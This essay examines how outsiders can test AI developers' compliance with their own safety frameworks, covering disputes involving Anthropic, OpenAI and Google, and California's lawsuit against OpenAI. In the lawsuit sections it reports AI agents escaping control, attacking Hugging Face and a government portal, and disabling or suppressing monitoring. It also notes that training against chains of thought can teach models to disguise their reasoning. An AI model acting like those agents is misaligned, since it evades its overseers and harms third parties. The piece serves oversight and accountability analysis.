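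Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the kind of short safety report it had voluntarily committed to publish for significant models. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. It published the card in April, and Obsolete called it light on details. The delay in publishing the card is almost no evidence of whether the tests were also late.

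### A promise that left the policy

Another dispute from 2025 could be tested without internal records. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised to define ASL-4 by the time the company reached ASL-3. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. According to Obsolete, the policy then in force lacked the promised full definition.

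Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete accepted this but pointed out that the new policy did not describe in detail the "warning sign evaluations" that the original promise also covered. These tests are meant to show that a model is getting close to the next level.

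Both sides were largely right. Anthropic did not break the policy in force in May 2025, because the promise was no longer in it. But it had dropped a promise that people had relied on, and it did not state this plainly in its main list of changes, although it discussed the change in a marked-up comparison linked from the same page. Anyone who had kept the 2023 text could establish all of this from public documents.

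### The Midas Project's claims against OpenAI

The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has made the most direct accusations under California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Fortune reported the first in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution. The Midas Project said OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required such a model to have safeguards against misaligned behaviour (behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions), and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

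OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for a model that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work by itself for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It said it was confident that it complied with the law. OpenAI's internal assessment of the model's autonomy, with its date, would help test this answer. So would any internal note from before the release showing that staff already read the clause this way, because an interpretation that first appears after an accusation deserves less weight.

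The second, simpler set of claims concerns OpenAI's risk tiers. In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear danger, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, and place it in one of three risk tiers in each category. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published no tiers for its next three major releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project counts at least three violations.

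OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with legal requirements. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "Critical" for cyber, so it could argue that it did the substance of the cyber risk work under that framework. That argument is much weaker for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it.

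OpenAI did not publish the tiers in its system cards, but staff may have assigned them privately. OpenAI's quoted replies do not address this. The difference matters legally because OpenAI did not follow its framework if nobody assigned a tier. If staff did the assessment but the company published no summary of it, the problem falls under SB 53's separate rule on transparency reports. A dated tier decision for each model, tied to the model's digest, would show which happened.

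Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, so the Midas Project cannot take either claim to court under that law. Both claims remain accusations. The statutory maximum penalty for three violations is $3 million.

### Was Anthropic's analysis of Mythos late?

Anthropic has faced a similar accusation over Claude Mythos Preview. Version 3.0 of its policy took effect on February 24, 2026, the day staff began using the model. Under that version, whenever Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its last Risk Report, it had to publish a discussion of how the model changed its risk analysis. It also had to do so within 30 days of determining that an internal model posed "significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models".

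Anthropic published its discussion of Mythos Preview on April 7, when it announced the model. The LessWrong forum post *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos* argues that this was probably too late under the first rule and possibly under the second, though nobody claims that the analysis is missing.

The first argument depends on what "publicly deploy" means, which the policy did not define. Anthropic said in its announcement that many of its launch partners, who included Microsoft, Google and Cisco, had already been using the model for several weeks. If their access counted as public deployment, the discussion was due weeks earlier.

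One commenter replied that "public" naturally means available to the general public, which the model was not. Anthropic says in the system card that it decided against making the model generally available. But in explaining its risk update in the same card, Anthropic cites the rule on releasing significantly more capable models, which suggests it thought the April 7 release had triggered that rule. If giving a limited group of organisations access in April triggered the rule, it is hard to see why giving a smaller group access in March did not. The commenter answered that someone may have copied the passage from an earlier card, or drafted it while Anthropic still planned a general release.

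Anthropic's reading of "public" fits the word's ordinary meaning better, but its own card is hard to reconcile with that reading. Anthropic's access records would show when the first outside customer used the model. A note written before that date, explaining why the release did not count as public, would be even more useful because it would show that someone had considered the rule.

Under the second rule, a 30-day period starting on February 24 would have ended in late March. The discussion came out on April 7, so it was late only if Anthropic made its determination before about March 8. Anthropic has not published the date of any such determination. The policy set no deadline for making one, and the July 2026 version still does not.

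It is also unclear whether the model met the test. Anthropic concluded that the risk from misaligned behaviour was "very low, but higher than for previous models". If "significant" refers to the size of the increase, the rule may well have applied, since Anthropic also said the model could significantly affect its earlier risk assessment. If it refers to the total risk, "very low" does not seem to qualify. The post calls this part of the case "iffy". Anthropic reworded the phrase on April 2, but a checker has to use the February wording, because any deadline counted from the first day of internal use had passed by then.

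Anthropic does not appear to have replied publicly. The post describes the dispute as nitpicking over details that matter little for the largest risks, but argues that a company that cannot follow its own checklist in an easy case will probably do worse under pressure in a hard one. That seems right, though one ambiguous deadline is weak evidence that Anthropic cannot follow its checklist.

### Reading dates and changelogs

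Version 3.0 of the policy removed some of Anthropic's older commitments and arrived on the day staff began using Mythos Preview, which raised a further suspicion. In the forum discussion *From Claude Mythos‘ system card*, one reader asked whether internal use of the model would have broken the previous policy. Another pointed out that if Anthropic had wanted to keep Mythos Preview out of its Risk Report, it could have waited until February 25 to start using the model. Because both events happened on the same day, it is unclear which came first.

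Two matching dates justify asking whether the events are connected, but they don't establish that they are. A large company does many things in a day, and a policy revision takes weeks to draft. The drafts and the board's approval would show when Anthropic settled on the new wording, and the computing records would show when the first internal job started. If the drafts predate any plan to use the model, the matching dates are only weak evidence of a connection.

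Changelogs can be more informative. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on April 7, and a changelog entry from April 10 clarifies that red-teamers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. Someone who read only the first version could have wrongly recorded that the whole system had been tested. Anthropic deserves credit for marking the change, but not every company will, so outsiders should save a dated copy of any document they rely on.

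Public evidence is most useful for testing an alleged breach when the rule requires the company to publish something. Anyone can check that a system card lacks a risk tier or that a model card came out three weeks after the model. If the required step takes place inside the company, a missing document is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the step was skipped.

### What California alleges against OpenAI

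On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that this was the first suit by a state over the cyberattacks. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants. It makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a phrase plaintiffs use for claims they believe but have not yet proved.

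One of the two claims relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. Because neither claim is brought directly under SB 53, the state can argue that the testing was unsafe and that OpenAI misdescribed it to the public, without having to prove that staff skipped a specific step in OpenAI's framework.

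The complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards while training and experimenting with models, and that it told the public it ran these sessions under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

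Testing without safeguards is often necessary for capability evaluations and is not in itself a breach. The state has a stronger argument about isolation and monitoring, which matter more once the safeguards are off.

Much of the press coverage ran together facts that OpenAI admits and conclusions that the state wants a court to draw. They stand as follows:

| Claim | Basis so far | Record that would test it |
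|---|---|---|
| Agents attacked Hugging Face in July | OpenAI disclosed it and outside investigators studied it | Little dispute remains |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | The state says OpenAI told it so | The list of incidents and what each agent did |
| OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs | Allegation | Monitoring alerts from those weeks, and who opened them |
| The attack was foreseeable | Allegation | Risk assessments and warnings written before July |
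| OpenAI misled the public about oversight | Allegation | Records of who watched each test, compared with public statements |
| OpenAI obstructed the investigation | Allegation, which OpenAI denies | The state's requests and the documents OpenAI produced |

Bonta spoke of "80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. According to Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026), OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. In reply, the state points to an agent that broke into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

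The parties will probably fight most over whether the attack was foreseeable. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence of what capable agents can do without proper safeguards. OpenAI said this after the attack, so it does not show what the company expected beforehand. Earlier warnings would be better evidence. The New York Times reported that two employees had emailed executives about poor monitoring months before the attack, and the state could seek those emails through the court.

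OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He also cited the company's technical report, the independent report and OpenAI's stronger safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Other companies' incidents make it more plausible that the problem is technically hard, but they are not evidence of whether OpenAI's description of its own oversight was true.

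The state wants court orders that change how OpenAI tests models, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading communication to the public. Either way, the orders would matter more than the penalties. No court had ruled on any of this when IBTimes UK reported on the suit.

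Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a private nonprofit, sued OpenAI first, in late September, relying on a state law against unauthorised computer access. *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (California Political Review, 2026) reports that the group does not claim to have been hacked itself. Its founder said somebody had to act after Hugging Face indicated that it would not. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". Under the Unfair Competition Law, a private plaintiff normally has to have lost money or property, an obstacle the Attorney General does not face.

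### How regulators obtain records

A regulator can demand records before it sues. California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September, about seven weeks before filing its complaint. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company. If a company refuses to comply, the state can ask a judge to compel it.

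The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued its own subpoena in August, which defines its terms carefully. "You" covers six OpenAI entities and their employees, board members and affiliates, so the company cannot answer that the documents belong to a sister organisation. The "July 2026 Intrusion" includes every event described in OpenAI's blog post about the attack, which leaves little room to dispute which events the state means. The state is investigating whether OpenAI broke consumer protection laws and has requested all potentially relevant documents and data, according to the Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

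A broad request for records can capture evidence that the regulator did not know to ask for, but it can also produce so many documents that a missing step is hard to find. To establish whether staff skipped a required step, the regulator would do better to add a narrow request for three things for each model digest: a list of every required step, the log entry or waiver for each step, and a list of the computing jobs that loaded that digest. For each step, the company would then have to produce an entry or waiver, or say that none exists.

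California says OpenAI's answers were inadequate. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the complaint, via CyberScoop, as saying that OpenAI supplied only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the Attorney General's office several times. Both accounts could be accurate, since OpenAI could have given briefings without supplying the logs investigators would need to check them.

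Bonta was among the officials who cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), summarising a Politico report, says the agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. If that duty covers experimental models, Bonta may also be entitled to the committee's review of the ones that attacked Hugging Face. If there was no review, OpenAI would then have missed a required step, which would be easier to prove than unfairness or nuisance.

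Now that the state has sued, it can also use discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that the public may never see that account if the parties settle before trial.

### When the records do not exist

A subpoena can only produce records that somebody made and kept. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records about Hugging Face, which should stop the kind of routine deletion that left investigators without Boeing's security video. But the demand came after the attack, so it cannot bring back anything OpenAI had already deleted.

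Some records may never have existed because an AI agent disabled the monitoring that would have created them. According to the Associated Press, the complaint notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can do this, a gap in the log might mean that nothing happened or that an agent hid what it did. A developer should store its logs where the agents it monitors cannot reach them and treat missing monitor output as an alert.

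Investigators can sometimes fill gaps in a developer's records with records held by others. Hugging Face's servers held traces of the attack regardless of what OpenAI had kept, and a cloud provider's bills can show that a computing job ran. Such records help establish what a model did, but they are much less useful for showing that an employee read an alert or approved a test, because only the developer would have a record of that.

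The law treats destroying a record more harshly than never making one. California's rules of evidence let a jury consider that a party wilfully suppressed evidence. In federal courts, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only after finding that the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. Neither rule helps much against a developer that never logged its safeguard tests, because it had no test records to suppress or lose.

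American employment law has a better way of handling missing records. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), workers could not prove their exact hours because their employer had not kept proper records. The Supreme Court held that they needed only enough evidence to support a reasonable inference about their hours, which the employer then had to rebut. The court thought it unfair to let the employer benefit from its failure to keep records the law required.

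The last condition is the difficult one to meet in AI cases. SB 53 requires companies to keep the unredacted versions of documents they redact, but it does not require a log of every evaluation. Unless a law or the company's own framework requires a record, a company without one has broken no rule, and a court has less reason to shift the burden.

### Does a good log make a company easier to sue?

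Keeping detailed records can increase a developer's expected penalty, because it makes a breach easier to prove. Suppose that two developers each release a model without a required safeguard test, and that a proven breach brings the maximum penalty of $1 million. The first keeps a detailed log, so an investigator has a 90% chance of proving the breach. The second keeps almost no records, so the chance is 20%. The expected penalty is $900,000 for the first developer and $200,000 for the second, although both skipped the same test.

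Publishing the facts exposes a company to further complaints and criticism. The figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI and is now in a complaint against it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* draws on Anthropic's admission that a technical error had exposed about 8% of chains of thought, the model's written reasoning, to the system that scored the model in training. This can teach a model to disguise its reasoning. Redwood thanked Anthropic for reporting the error and encouraged it to continue, but a company lawyer would pay more attention to the criticism in the title.

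Logs also protect a company. A developer accused of ignoring warnings can show who opened each alert and what they did next. A signed note of how staff interpreted an unclear rule would help OpenAI a lot in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, or Anthropic in the one over Mythos Preview, if it was written before the accusation. Staff who keep good logs will probably also catch more missing tests before release, so the company will commit fewer breaches. The example above leaves this out because it assumes that both developers broke the rule once, which makes the careless developer look better than it should.

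Detailed logs are therefore most dangerous to a company when the law punishes any departure from the company's own written commitments, as California's SB 53 does, and less so when a court asks whether the company behaved reasonably. In practice, a lawyer may give the first danger more weight because it is easier to see. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks while officials check what companies claim. Companies that were afraid to keep detailed logs would defeat that purpose, because officials would lack the records they need to check those claims.

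Lawmakers have tried several remedies for the same problem in other fields, and each could be adapted to safety steps.

The simplest remedy is to require developers to keep the record and to penalise a missing record as heavily as a missing test. In the example, the careless developer would then also face a 90% chance of a $1 million penalty, if an investigator can spot a missing log as easily as a missing test. The law would have to specify which steps need a log entry, or companies would argue about that instead.

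Regulators can also reduce penalties for companies that report themselves. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, a company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid all of the penalty that reflects the seriousness of the offence. If an AI regulator cut the penalty by even 75%, the careful developer would pay $250,000 for the skipped test. With both remedies in place, it would be clearly better off than a competitor without a log. The reduction should not cover repeated or deliberate breaches, since companies could otherwise treat the reduced penalty as a fee for skipping tests.

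A third remedy keeps some documents out of court. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects the analyses that American hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, so that staff can discuss mistakes frankly. It does not protect the patient's medical record. An AI law could make the same distinction, protecting a developer's review of why its team missed a test but not the log that records the omission. The privilege would have to be narrow, because a company could otherwise label every awkward document a safety review. Courts have mostly been reluctant to create such a privilege without legislation, for a similar reason.

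Others have proposed protecting the company itself. The original 2025 version of SB 813, a California bill, would have given developers a defence against some injury claims if a state-approved private body had certified their model. This would reward companies for accepting outside checks, but a certificate for Larch might not show that anyone had run its safeguard test. A better version would make the defence depend on a complete record for the model that caused the harm.
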